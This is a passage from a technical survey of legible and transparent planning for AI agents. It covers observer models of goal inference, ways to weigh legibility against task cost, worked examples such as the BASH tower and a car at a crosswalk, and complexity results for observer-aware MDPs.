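A maximally legible policy can be arbitrarily worse at the task than an optimal one, as Miura and Zilberstein remark. Suppose that going in through the side door costs an extra 100, and that the observer doesn't consider the possibility that the agent acts at random. An agent bound for A would almost never use the door, but it would still be about 2.7 times as likely to do so as an agent bound for B. The move through the door to L therefore raises the observer's belief in A to 0.73, while the move to J leaves it at 0.50. A purely legible agent bound for A would use the door however large the extra cost.

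An observer who considers that the agent may be acting at random would conclude from such a move that it is, so including this hypothesis limits this kind of waste. It can't limit costs the observer doesn't know about, such as wear on a motor.

Less contrived tasks produce the same behaviour. In one of Miura and Zilberstein's examples, a car is meant to show a pedestrian that it is aware of them. Each step has a cost of 1 at the car's preferred speeds and 5 at any other speed, but the most legible policy is to brake immediately and come to a complete stop.

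#### Weighing legibility against the task

The simplest remedy is a weighted sum:

R = (1 − λ) × task reward + λ × belief reward

Miura and Zilberstein use this form in their 2024 paper, but their λ is the weight on the task. In the two-route example, with the summed Euclidean distances, the route through J scores −4(1 − λ) − 1.01λ and the route through L scores −5(1 − λ) − 0.55λ. The route through L scores higher if λ is above about 0.69.

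That number depends on the units. If every move cost 10 instead of 1, and the designer divided β by 10 so that the observer drew the same conclusions, λ would have to exceed 0.96. The OAMDP also doesn't help the designer choose λ, because it treats the observer as passive. The model includes how sure the pedestrian is but not what the pedestrian would do with that certainty, so λ has to stand in for the benefit. With a full multi-agent model, the agent can work out whether legibility would help anyone and skip it if not, but such models are much harder to solve.

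A message can sometimes replace a more costly action. In the 2024 paper, the agent can send messages as it moves. Each message has a cost, and the observer thinks true messages are more likely than false ones. In the experiments, the observer expects a true message with probability 0.4, a false one with probability 0.1, and otherwise silence. If an agent in the two-route example went to J and sent the message "A", the observer's belief in A would be 0.77, compared with 0.69 for a silent agent at L. If the message costs less than one move, sending it therefore produces a stronger belief in A than using the side door, at a lower cost.

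An agent can also combine messages and movements so that each makes different goals less likely. In the paper's example, a maze has five goals of different colours and shapes. The agent first moves in a direction that makes two of them unlikely, then sends "green", which counts against a third, and "square", which counts against a fourth. If the agent had sent "green" before moving, one of the two goals made unlikely by the movement would still have been a strong candidate.

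#### Setting a budget

If a designer finds it easier to set a minimum level of task performance than to choose a weight, they can use a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises legibility subject to a minimum expected return on the task. The side door takes five moves, so a limit of four rules it out, while an average limit of 4.5 lets the agent use it half the time. Miura and Zilberstein considered this approach but were wary of how much computation it requires. The standard method is a linear program with variables for every reachable state, and a legible MDP has more states because it treats each pairing of a task state and a belief as a separate state. The limit also applies only to the average, so a policy that usually does well on the task can meet it even if it occasionally does very badly.

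For robot motion, Dragan and Srinivasa capped the cost of each path. Their derivation shows that when the cap binds, it acts like a weight on cost. The optimiser in effect maximises legibility minus a multiple of the path's cost, and it computes that multiple itself.

They then tested different caps by showing people videos of a point moving towards one of two goals and asking them to stop the video when they were confident of the goal. The caps ranged from no exaggeration to a cost of 320. Across 297 usable responses, performance improved up to a cap of 40 and then levelled off. It didn't clearly fall at 320, but people at that setting either guessed at the beginning or waited until the end. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a path and then had to name the goal. They were more confident and more often right at 40 than at either extreme. The figure of 40 is specific to that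 scene and its cost function, but the results suggest that a designer can find a cap by testing a few values on people, and that relying on the observer model alone would have made the cap too high.

Miura and Zilberstein's own proposal is a limit on each step. The agent may take an action a in state s only if

V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ≤ δ

where V* and Q* are the optimal values for the original task. The left side is how much the agent would lose by taking a now and acting optimally from then on. At the start of the two-route example V* is −4 and the move to L has a Q-value of −5, so the rule permits the side door only if δ is at least 1. At δ = 0 the agent can choose only among optimal actions, and gets whatever legibility is free.

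This rule is easy to apply because the planner can remove the forbidden actions before it reasons about beliefs. It is also good at preventing single catastrophic choices. In the crosswalk example, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000, so a δ of 1 rules out any action that raises the chance of a collision by more than 0.1 percentage points, other things being equal.

Small losses can still add up. Without discounting, the expected total loss is the sum of the losses at each step, so a run of n steps can lose up to nδ. A δ of 1 also permits the agent to return from L to S, since that too loses one move, so the rule would let it walk between S and L forever. In this example, only the belief reward prevents this, because each return is evidence against A.

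### Policies that never finish

Some belief rewards give the agent a reason to go on forever. Suppose an agent can repeat a small gesture that halves the observer's remaining doubt each time. The gestures incur penalties of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, which always add up to less than 0.4. To reach its goal, the agent must also walk past a rival goal. This incurs a penalty of 0.5 if it leaves immediately, and each gesture beforehand halves that penalty. If the agent makes n gestures before leaving, its total penalty is 0.4 + 0.1/2ⁿ. Another gesture always lowers this total, so the best policy never leaves.

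Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, trace the problem to penalties that shrink towards zero, because an endless series of them can have a finite total. The usual belief rewards have a maximum of zero, so the penalties can shrink this way. They fix this by adding the task reward with a small positive weight, provided that every move before the end has a strictly negative task reward. Without discounting, an endless run then has an infinite total penalty, so the agent must finish. In the gesture example, the first four gestures improve the score by 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.00625. If each gesture also carried a penalty of 0.01, the agent would stop after three.

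Lepers and colleagues saw a mild form of this behaviour in a maze where the observer can see only some of the cells. Even with the task reward included, the agent returned to a visible cell several times before starting the long walk to its goal, because any remaining doubt would have been penalised on every step of that walk. It didn't go back and forth when the remaining path was short. Each move cost 0.01. Compared with the shortest-path policy, the legible one raised the discounted task cost from 0.13 to 0.15 for one goal and from 0.11 to 0.18 for another. Its combined score, which includes the penalties for doubt, improved from −4.12 to −3.59 and from −3.56 to −3.10.

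The guarantee applies only without discounting. At γ = 0.99, the value used in the maze, an endless run at 0.01 per move has a total task cost of only 1. An agent could accept that cost if staying put reduced its penalties for doubt by more than 1, so a designer who uses discounting has to check that the weight on the task is large enough.

MacNally and colleagues don't require the agent to reach its goal while it is communicating. In their example, a robot whose goal is to spell BASH rather than HABS quickly builds ASH on top of the B that should come first. Its only remaining move is to lift the A off, and if it estimates that the observer is still unconvinced, it may put the A back and repeat the gesture. They suggest switching to an ordinary goal-directed planner once the observer has confirmed the goal. This gets the task done, but the demonstration creates extra work, because the robot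 then has to take the tower apart to reach the B.

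## Choosing actions that reveal the goal early in deterministic problems

When every action has only one outcome, each sequence of actions produces one sequence of observer beliefs. The planner doesn't have to prepare for unexpected outcomes, so it can search for a revealing sequence of actions much as other planners search for a short one. MacNally and colleagues developed transparent planning for this setting in 2018, two years before the legible MDP. In transparent planning, the agent acts so that the observer identifies its true goal. *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of related terms, treats transparency as equivalent to legibility.

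Communicating through actions has practical advantages. A person supervising a team of robots could watch what they do, but couldn't follow them all if each announced its intentions aloud. The agent and the observer also only need to agree on what natural behaviour looks like, not on a shared code.

### Turning the task into a search

MacNally and colleagues describe the world in the language of classical planning. A state is a list of facts, such as "A is on B". An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A transparent planning task is a tuple ⟨X, A, s₀, Ω, q, G, G*, P, Prob⟩:

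- X and A are the state variables and the actions, and s₀ is the starting state.
- Ω and q describe what the agent can sense, in case it can't see the whole state.
- G is the set of candidate goals and G* is the true one.
- P is the rule that the agent thinks the observer uses to get from the observed actions O to a belief over the goals, and Prob is the observer's prior.

MacNally and colleagues call the last pair, P and Prob, the observer stereotype.

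They then turn the task into a goal POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the full state, so it keeps a probability distribution over the states it might be in. In a goal POMDP, the agent looks for actions that make this distribution satisfy a target condition. The translation adds a hidden variable, y, for the goal that the observer attributes to the agent. The distribution over y starts at the observer's prior, and each action updates it by Bayes' rule. The value of y doesn't depend on whether the agent has physically reached a goal, because the observer may think that goal is only a stop on the way to another.

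In the problems MacNally and colleagues tested, the agent sees the whole world and gets no feedback from the observer. The agent's actions so far then determine the observer's belief, so the planner can store that belief alongside the facts about the world and use an ordinary search algorithm.

The target condition is the stopping rule introduced earlier, which requires the true goal's probability to exceed every rival's by at least 1/n, where n is the number of candidate goals. The rule becomes much more lenient as n grows. If all the rivals are equally likely, the true goal needs a probability of only (2n − 1)/n², which is less than 0.10 for 20 goals. An observer who has to act on the inference would usually want more certainty.

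Many sequences may satisfy the rule, so the planner scores each one by its average reward per action, using the Euclidean reward described earlier.

### Three ways to recognise a plan

The observer stereotypes come from research on plan recognition, the problem of inferring an agent's goal and plan from its actions. MacNally and colleagues used three, which they call RG09, RG10 and POM17 after their inventors and dates.

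The RG09 observer expects perfect efficiency. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, accept a goal only if at least one of its cheapest plans contains the observed actions in the order seen. Other actions may come in between. If c(G) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G, and c(G, O) is the cost of the cheapest one that contains O, then

P(O | G) = 1 if c(G, O) = c(G), and 0 otherwise.

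In the two-route example, the move to J leaves the belief in A at 0.50, and one step down the branch toward A raises it to 1. The move to L isn't on an optimal route to either goal, so both likelihoods are zero and the belief is undefined under Bayes' rule.

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, allowed for inefficient agents. The RG10 observer compares the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions with the cheapest one that doesn't:

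P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

(MacNally and colleagues print the exponent with a minus sign, which would make inefficient behaviour more likely. The sign here follows from the original equations.) This is a Boltzmann observer that judges whole plans instead of single actions. Comparing the two plans captures how strongly a goal predicts the behaviour. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally has three possible goals above it, and only one is straight ahead. A step up is efficient for all three, but only an agent bound for the middle goal would need a longer route to avoid it, so the step is evidence for that goal.

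The same reasoning applies at J. Without the direct move to J, an agent heading for A needs five steps, but one heading for B needs eleven because it has to go through the passage to A and back up the branch. With β = 1 and equal priors, the move to J lowers the belief that the goal is A to 0.42, while the move to L raises it to 0.69.

RG10 uses the best plan to represent all the others. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of 0.5, whereas counting all four plans would give 0.25.

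POM17, from *Landmark-Based Heuristics for Goal Recognition* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2017), uses landmarks instead of plan costs. Landmarks are facts or actions that no plan for a goal can avoid. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019), a longer account, gives an example in which an agent stacks blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. After the agent takes E off A and puts it on D, it has achieved 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD, so RED is the best guess. An agent can't raise this score by repeating a step, because each landmark counts only once.

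MacNally and colleagues use a rough version of the idea:

P(O | G) ∝ (number of landmark actions for G in O) / (number of candidate goals whose landmarks overlap with those of G)

This observer can miss a goal entirely. In the two-route example, the routes to A have no action in common, so A has no landmark actions, and nothing the agent does on the way there would count as evidence for A.

### Finding the next action quickly

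Plan recognition is slow if it uses exact plan costs. Ramírez and Geffner needed between 20 and 35 minutes, on average, to recognise one of 20 possible words with an optimal planner, and about 53 seconds with a fast planner that returns the first plan it finds. Each answer required solving 40 planning problems, two for each word. A transparent planner has to update the observer's belief in every state it considers, so it needs an estimate that is much faster to compute.

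MacNally and colleagues estimate costs with hFF, a standard heuristic that solves a simplified version of the problem in which actions can make facts true but never false. It works reasonably well for plans that contain the observed actions. It is less informative for plans that must avoid the observed sequence, because that condition already holds at the start, before any action has happened.

They therefore approximate c(G, not O) by breaking the observed sequence at one action at a time. For each action, the method assumes that the agent has carried out everything before it, blocks that action until the agent has done something else, and uses hFF to estimate the cost of reaching the goal from there. Adding the cost of the earlier actions gives the total cost of departing from the sequence at that point. The lowest total over all the points is the estimate of c(G, not O). When the search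 extends a sequence by one action, it only has to compute the total for the new departure point, because it has already stored the lowest of the earlier totals.

The search also discards most states. It keeps a state only if the state has a fact, or a probability for one of the goals (rounded to two decimal places), that no earlier state in the search had. The search ends quickly because there are only so many facts and rounded probabilities. But new combinations of old facts don't count, so it can miss a good plan that depends on one.

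When states include probabilities as well as facts, the agent may be able to undo a move. Undoing a move can give the observer a new belief, so the search may keep the resulting state. If only facts counted, the search would discard it.

The search first examines the surviving states with the best average reward so far. When it finds one that satisfies the stopping rule, it returns the first action on the path to it, even if a longer search would have found a state with a better average. If no state satisfies the rule, it returns the first action towards the best state it found. The agent takes that action and searches again.

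### BASH or HABS

MacNally and colleagues illustrate what this kind of observer rewards with a robot that wants to build a tower of blocks reading BASH from top to bottom. The observer thinks the goal could also be HABS. Their account implies that H starts on top of B, with A and S loose on the table. Either word takes eight actions to build, and the efficient way to begin is to take H off B and put it on the table, which reveals nothing about which word the robot is building.

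The robot instead picks up S and puts it on H, then picks up A and puts it on S. This spells ASH on top of B. For each word, the table gives the exact minimum cost of a plan that contains the observed actions.

| Observed so far | BASH | HABS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 |
| Picks up S | 8 | 10 |
| Puts S on H | 8 | 12 |
| Picks up A and puts it on S | 8 | 16 |
| Lifts A off and puts it back | 10 | 18 |

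S must be at the bottom of HABS and is already on the table, so a robot spelling HABS does not need to touch it. With β = 1, the first action raises the RG10 observer's belief in BASH from 0.50 to 0.89, which satisfies the stopping rule.

The BASH column stays at 8 because all four actions also appear, in the same order, in an efficient plan for BASH that starts by moving H to the table. The RG10 observer allows for actions it didn't see, so it treats the robot as perfectly efficient. In fact, H is still on B, and the robot needs 12 more actions to finish, for a total of 16. An observer who had seen every action would know this and might find the robot's behavior confusing.

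As mentioned earlier, the robot may keep lifting A off and putting it back once ASH is complete. MacNally and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which an adult repeatedly bumped into a closed cupboard to show a toddler that the adult wanted to put something inside. The observer model doesn't fully support this comparison. With exact costs, each repetition adds two actions to both words, so the gap between them stays at eight and the observer learns practically nothing new.

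### The test against LAMA

To check whether ordinary efficient behaviour reveals the goal just as quickly, MacNally and colleagues compared their planner with LAMA, which looks for a good plan for the true goal and ignores observers. They used 184 problems in nine domains, including grid navigation, deliveries, a simplified version of the board game Ticket to Ride and a hacker's attacks on servers. In each run, a simulated observer started out considering every goal equally likely and watched the agent until the observer's belief satisfied the stopping rule.

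The simulated observer could be any of the three types, but the transparent planner always assumed an RG10 observer with β = 1. The table gives the average number of actions the transparent planner needed to convince the observer, as a multiple of the number LAMA needed. Values below 1 mean that the transparent planner needed fewer actions.

| Domain | RG10 observer | RG09 observer | POM17 observer |
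|---|---|---|---|
| Block words | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Grid | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Grid with obstacles | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Ticket to Ride | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Campus | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.34 |
| Intrusion detection | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.92 |
| Logistics | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Kitchen | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.76 |
| Rover | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.78 |

With the RG10 observer, the transparent planner was faster than LAMA in 141 problems, slower in one, and tied in the rest. When it was faster, it saved between one action (in Rover) and five (in the open grid) on average. It took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to choose each action, usually somewhat longer than LAMA.

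The advantage disappeared with the POM17 observer. The transparent planner was faster in 30 problems and LAMA in 56. In the intrusion domain, the transparent planner needed almost twice as many actions on average.

MacNally and colleagues conclude that their planner overfits observers who reason about plan costs. The planner was not trained on data, so "overfits" here means that it exploits the details of one observer model. Its good results with RG09 are weak evidence that its behaviour is clear in general, because RG09 and RG10 both look for low-cost plans that contain the observed actions. POM17 instead counts achieved landmarks, and the transparent planner often delays the actions that achieve them. For example, a robot that keeps stacking and unstacking the same block achieves no new landmarks. In the campus, kitchen and intrusion domains, each goal has few possible plans and most of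 their actions are landmarks, so any delay makes the goal harder for POM17 to recognise early.

This result is harder to interpret because LAMA uses landmarks to guide its own search, so it tends to do what a POM17 observer looks for. Another efficient planner might not have done as well. The 45 grid problems, which all ended in ties under POM17, may be a poor test of either planner, since an open grid offers so many routes that few individual moves are unavoidable. MacNally and colleagues also didn't test a transparent planner that assumes a POM17 observer, though they suggest it could work well.

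No people took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show which of the three observers is most like a person. MacNally and colleagues left that question to future work, along with whether people interpret the behaviour differently if they know the agent is trying to communicate.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* avoids needing a special planner by generating many complete plans and choosing the most legible one. In *Thesis Contents*, Persiani lists it as a 2021 workshop paper.

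The method scores how similar the observer's belief is to certainty in the true goal. It does this after every action in a plan and takes a weighted average. The designer can give early actions more weight, but the experiments weighted them all equally. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. A planner finds k different plans that reach the true goal.
2. The method translates the problem and the plans into the observer's version of the task.
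3. It chooses the plan with the highest value of average legibility − κ × plan length, where κ is a penalty for each action (the paper calls it γ).

One step can make a plan less legible before a later step makes it much more legible, so a search can't safely abandon a plan because its start is confusing. Guaranteeing the most legible plan would require checking every plan up to a given length. Generating k plans and picking the most legible of them is more practical, but the planner doesn't account for the observer when generating them, so the most legible plan overall may not be included.

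The observer also uses plan costs. To find the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions, the method gives each of these actions an extra effect, a marker that appears only if the previous action's marker is already there, and adds the last marker to the goal. Any plan that an ordinary planner finds for this modified problem must include the observed actions in the right order. Ramírez and Geffner used the same technique in RG10.

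The difference from RG10 is that this observer uses a ratio:

P(O | G) ∝ exp(R/τ), where R = c(G) / c(G, O)

R is 1 if the observed actions are efficient for the goal and falls towards 0 as they become more wasteful. τ controls how strongly the observer responds. Because R is a ratio, multiplying all the costs by ten does not change it, so the designer does not have to choose β to suit the units. However, a wasted step lowers R less in a long task. One extra action lowers R to 0.83 if the shortest plan has five steps, but only to 0.98 if it has fifty.

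Any behaviour also gives only limited evidence, because R can't exceed 1. In the two-route example with τ = 1, the move to L raises the belief in A from 0.50 to only 0.53, and no behaviour could raise it above 0.73. A smaller τ makes the observer more responsive. At τ = 0.1, the same move raises the belief to 0.79.

#### Where legibility could and couldn't improve

Persiani and Hellström tested the method on ten problems in each of nine domains, with four candidate goals per problem. The table compares the most legible of 200 plans with the optimal plan, for an observer who sees every action. Each cell gives the legibility ratio, then the length ratio.

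| Domain | No length penalty | κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08, 3.21 | 1.43, 1.17 |
| Block words | 2.44, 6.24 | 1.24, 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58, 1.30 | 1.16, 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43, 1.26 | 1.16, 1.11 |
| Satellite | 1.38, 1.34 | 1.20, 1.20 |
| Campus | 1.32, 1.10 | 1.26, 1.10 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 1.08, 1.20 | 1.04, 1.05 |
| Grid | 1.03, 1.35 | 1.00, 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

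The legibility ratios are better for comparing domains than for judging how much an observer would notice. The method measures similarity with cross-entropy, which isn't on the same scale as the observer's confidence, so a ratio of 2 doesn't mean the observer is twice as sure.

Persiani and Hellström's results for individual domains don't support their claim that longer plans always made it possible to increase legibility, although their averages across domains do. In the intrusion domain, their method found no plan more legible than the optimal one unless the observer missed some of the actions. In the grid, plans that were 35% longer improved legibility by only 3%. If nearly every action is necessary for the goal, as MacNally and colleagues found in domains like intrusion detection, alternative plans can improve legibility only slightly.

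Yet the transparent planner convinced an RG10 observer sooner than LAMA in 19 of 23 intrusion problems. The two experiments used different observers and problems, so they aren't directly comparable. The transparent planner could also postpone its goal, and its score counted only the actions it took to convince the observer. Persiani and Hellström's method has to choose a complete plan and averages legibility over all of it, including the part after the goal has become obvious.

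In logistics and block words, most of the improvement required much longer plans. Persiani and Hellström found that loops of actions could increase legibility indefinitely there. Requiring the plan to reach its goal doesn't prevent this, because a plan can repeat a loop many times and still finish. Averaging over the steps favors loops, since extra steps taken while the observer is fairly sure of the goal raise the average, as stepping back did in the two-route example.

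The length penalty controls this, but it is hard to set. At κ = 0.01, the chosen plans for block words were still two and a half times as long as necessary. At κ = 0.1, they were as short as the optimal plans, but legibility didn't improve, and the average gain across all nine domains was only about 1%.

Without a penalty, the average legibility ratio also rose with the number of plans, from 1.31 with 50 plans to 1.43 with 100 and 1.54 with 200. More plans might therefore have raised it further, although the average length ratio also rose, from 1.36 to 2.09. Scoring each additional plan takes a lot of computation because the method has to solve a new planning problem for every goal after every action. For 200 plans of 17 actions each and four goals, that could mean 13,600 planning problems.

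## Planning over the observer's beliefs under uncertainty

When actions have random outcomes, a legible policy has to cover many more situations. In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, a move can go as intended or veer to either side, so ten moves under a single policy can play out in up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, and each may leave the observer with a different belief.

### Why the standard solvers don't carry over

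The usual way to solve an MDP is value iteration. It keeps one number for each state, an estimate of the best return from there, and repeatedly improves it:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Value iteration works only if the reward for a move depends on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A reward based on the observer's belief breaks that condition because the belief depends on earlier moves. In the two-route example with β = 1, again assuming that one in five attempts to reach the side door lands the agent at J, the observer's belief in A is 0.65 if the agent slipped to J and the observer saw what it was trying to do. If the agent walked to J on purpose, the belief is 0.45. One step down the branch towards A then raises the belief to 0.93 in the first case and 0.86 in the second, with Euclidean penalties of 0.10 and 0.20 for that step. The state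 and action are the same in both cases, so value iteration has no single reward to use.

The obvious fix is to store a value for each pair of state and belief. Lepers and colleagues write out this approach. If the observer uses Bayes' rule, the pairs form an ordinary MDP, and the same equation holds with (s, b) in place of s. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the number the agent could reach grows with every step. Some histories lead to the same belief, because Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods and the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but this only slows the growth.

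Planners for POMDPs can already handle infinitely many beliefs, but they track the agent's own belief about something it can't see, and update it from observations. A legible agent knows its goal and sees the whole state, and it is the observer who is uncertain.

Miura and Zilberstein explain why the problem can't be written as a POMDP by treating the goal as hidden and the agent's move as the observation. In the original two-route example, the observer thinks an agent bound for A would move to L with probability 0.27, and an agent bound for B with probability 0.12. In a POMDP, these would have to be the probabilities of observing a move to L after the agent has moved to L. Nothing else could be observed at that point, so the probabilities of all possible observations would add up to 0.27 or 0.12 instead of 1. The model that MacNally and colleagues called a POMDP doesn't update beliefs through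 observations either.

There is also a mathematical obstacle. Many POMDP solvers represent the value function with α-vectors. Each vector lists what one plan would be worth in each hidden state, and the value of a belief b is

V(b) = max over α of Σ b(s) α(s)

This function is convex and piecewise linear, so a computer can store it as a list of vectors. It has this shape only if the reward for a belief is a weighted average of the rewards for the individual states. Euclidean distance is not such an average when there are three or more goals.

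With two goals, the distance is linear in b(A), but the method fails even with a linear reward. Suppose the agent in the two-route example has one move left and its reward is the resulting b(A). Moving to L is best whatever the observer's prior belief, and it raises a belief of 0.2 to 0.36, 0.5 to 0.69 and 0.8 to 0.90. No set of α-vectors can reproduce these values, because α-vectors define a convex function, whose value at 0.5 can't exceed the average of its values at 0.2 and 0.8, which is 0.63 here. The curvature comes from the division in Bayes' rule. In a POMDP, this division cancels because the planner weights each new belief by the probability the agent assigns to the evidence. It doesn't cancel here because a legible agent chooses the evidence.

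Lepers and colleagues add that the best value can jump between neighbouring beliefs when the observer thinks some behaviour is impossible for one type of agent. If the observer is almost sure that an agent is of type C, and the agent then does something only types A and B can do, the observer switches to whichever of A or B held the remaining probability.

### What an OAMDP leaves out

Miura and Zilberstein show that an OAMDP is a special case of the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP). An agent in an I-POMDP has a belief over "interactive states", each of which combines a state of the world with a model of the other agent. This model covers what the other agent can perceive, what it has seen and done, and how it chooses its actions. The model can be a simple controller, or it can be another I-POMDP agent that models the first one in turn, down to some fixed depth.

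Five assumptions reduce this to an OAMDP:

| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The observer is passive and can only do nothing | A pedestrian who steps back, or a colleague who comes to help, because of what the agent did |
| The agent knows how the observer perceives and reasons | Doubt about whether the observer is paying attention, and learning about the observer along the way |
| The observer sees every state and action | Walls, poor light and glances away |
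| The agent sees the whole state | Noisy sensors on the agent |
| The reward depends on the observer only through their belief about the agent's type | A reward for the observer's comfort, or for what they go on to do |

The proof is by induction on time steps. At the start, the agent knows the state of the world and everything relevant about the observer. After each step, it sees the new state and knows that the observer saw the same state and the action that led there, so it can work out the observer's new belief exactly. The agent therefore always knows which interactive state it is in. The only randomness left is in how the world responds to its actions, which an MDP already describes.

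Miura and Zilberstein relax one of these assumptions in their maze, where the observer sees the agent's position but not the move it attempted. This causes no problem because the agent sees the same positions and can still calculate what the observer believes. Uncertainty about the observer would be a bigger problem. If the designer thinks β could be 0.5 or 2, an OAMDP has to use one value or some compromise, whereas an I-POMDP agent could plan for both possibilities.

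In their 2024 paper on messages, Miura and Zilberstein also assign the legible agent a level of reasoning. An agent at level 0 ignores the observer. The observer is at level 1 and assumes that the agent is at level 0, and the legible agent, at level 2, plans for that observer. A level 4 agent would plan for an observer who expects signals, but none of their examples goes beyond level 2.

### How hard the problem is

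Miura and Zilberstein consider the problem of deciding whether an OAMDP with a Bayesian observer and a horizon H has a policy with an expected return of at least a threshold K. The policy may depend on the whole history. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes.

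Showing that the question is in PSPACE is the easier half. The possible futures form a tree of depth H. A program can explore the tree one branch at a time, storing only the current branch and a running score at each level. This takes little memory but may take exponential time. The argument works only if the horizon isn't exponentially long and the program can compute the reward in a modest amount of memory.

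The other half of the proof encodes quantified Boolean formulas as planning problems. An example of such a formula is "for every y there is an x such that x = y", where x and y are each true or false. Deciding whether these formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. It can be viewed as a game in which the agent sets the "there is" variables and an opponent sets the "for every" variables, in the order they appear.

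Miura and Zilberstein build an OAMDP that encodes this game. The agent's action sets each "there is" variable to true or false, and a coin flip sets each "for every" variable. The state of the world records only the latest variable, so the earlier values are stored in the observer's belief. There is one type for each variable, and the observer is certain that an agent of that type would never make its variable false. If variable 3 comes out false, the probability of type 3 drops to zero and stays there. A dummy type that nothing rules out keeps the probabilities adding up to one, and another type is ruled out when the game ends. When all the variables have values, the true ones are those whose types still have some probability. The reward is 1 if the formula is true for those values and 0 otherwise.

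With K = 1, the agent has to win however the coins fall, so a good enough policy exists exactly when the formula is true. For "for every y there is an x such that x = y", the agent sees the coin flip and copies it, so its expected return is 1. If the quantifiers are reversed, the agent has to choose x before the flip. It then matches the coin half the time, so its expected return is 0.5, and the formula is false.

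Planning is still NP-hard when the policy is stationary and the world has no randomness, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause can be satisfied in three ways. The agent goes through the clauses in order and picks true or false each time a variable appears. It moves to the next clause when a choice satisfies the current one, and reaches a dead end if none of the three does. Because the agent could make the same variable true in one clause and false in another, the reward is 1 only if it reaches the end and its choices, which the observer's belief again records, are consistent. No run visits the same choice twice, so letting the policy depend on history wouldn't make this construction any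 easier.

Both proofs depend on features that ordinary legibility problems don't have. A formula with 50 variables needs 52 types, and computing the reward requires checking a logical formula against the pattern of zeros in the belief. With two candidate goals and a plain distance reward, the belief is a single number and the reward rises with it. Unless standard complexity assumptions are wrong, the theorems imply that no fast method solves every OAMDP with a Bayesian observer, but they don't establish that this two-goal case is hard. A designer with a short list of goals may face a much easier problem.

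The complexity results favour the OAMDP over the I-POMDP, for which Miura and Zilberstein cite a complexity doubly exponential in the size of the problem. The results also place OAMDPs in the same complexity class as finite-horizon POMDPs, so an efficient translation from one to the other must exist. However, the known translation goes through a logical formula, and solving the resulting POMDP would not help in practice.

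### Searching the tree with AO* and UCT

Miura and Zilberstein used two general methods for searching a tree in which the agent's choices alternate with random outcomes. Neither method requires α-vectors or a reward that is independent of history.

AO* repeatedly extends the best partial policy found so far at one of its unfinished ends, then passes the new information back to the root, which may change which partial policy looks best. It judges the unfinished ends by a heuristic estimate of the return still available. If this estimate is never too low, AO* is guaranteed to find an optimal policy. Good estimates are hard to find for beliefs, and Miura and Zilberstein used none. When rewards are never positive, an estimate of zero is never too low, but it doesn't help the search tell promising branches from poor ones.

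UCT samples the tree instead. It simulates many runs, called rollouts, from the starting point, and at each node n it tries the action with the highest value of

Q(n, a) + C √(2 log N(n) / N(n, a))

Q(n, a) is the average return so far from taking action a at node n, N(n) is the number of visits to the node, and N(n, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. Miura and Zilberstein set C to the current value estimate so that exploration scales with the size of the rewards.

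When a rollout reaches a new node, UCT estimates the node's value by averaging over ten simulated episodes that follow a base policy from there. The base policy was the optimal policy for the task and ignored the observer. UCT would find the best policy if it ran for long enough, but there is no guarantee about how good its policy is after any fixed number of rollouts.

### A car at a crosswalk

Besides the maze and the blocks, Miura and Zilberstein tested these methods on the crosswalk example. The car has 31 possible positions and speeds from 0 to 4, and each action can raise or lower its speed by up to 2. The pedestrian has 11 possible positions. At each step, the pedestrian moves forward one position with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. The two collide if the car is between positions 17 and 21 while the pedestrian is between 4 and 8. The car's preferred speeds are 2 and 3.

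The observer is unsure whether the car is aware of the pedestrian. An unaware car acts as though there were no collision penalty, so it has no reason to leave its preferred speeds. This is why braking at once is so legible. With β = 0.25, a step at any other speed is penalized by 4 more and so looks about 2.7 times (a factor of e) less likely than a step at a preferred speed, other things being equal. With β = 1, it would look about 55 times less likely.

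In a second version, the uncertainty is about whether the crosswalk is close to the pedestrian or far away. If it is far, the pedestrian is in the car's path only between positions 7 and 10, and the car needn't slow down. The legible policy in the far case is to accelerate before the crosswalk. In the close case, the car would gain little by accelerating because it would probably have to stop for the pedestrian later.

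The pedestrian in this model walks but never reacts to the car. Miura and Zilberstein admit that this isn't strictly true, but argue that the car has to adapt to the pedestrian, not the reverse. That is a fair defence for a planner meant to avoid collisions, but a weaker one for a planner meant to signal, since a car usually signals because the pedestrian is still deciding whether to cross.

### What the search methods achieved

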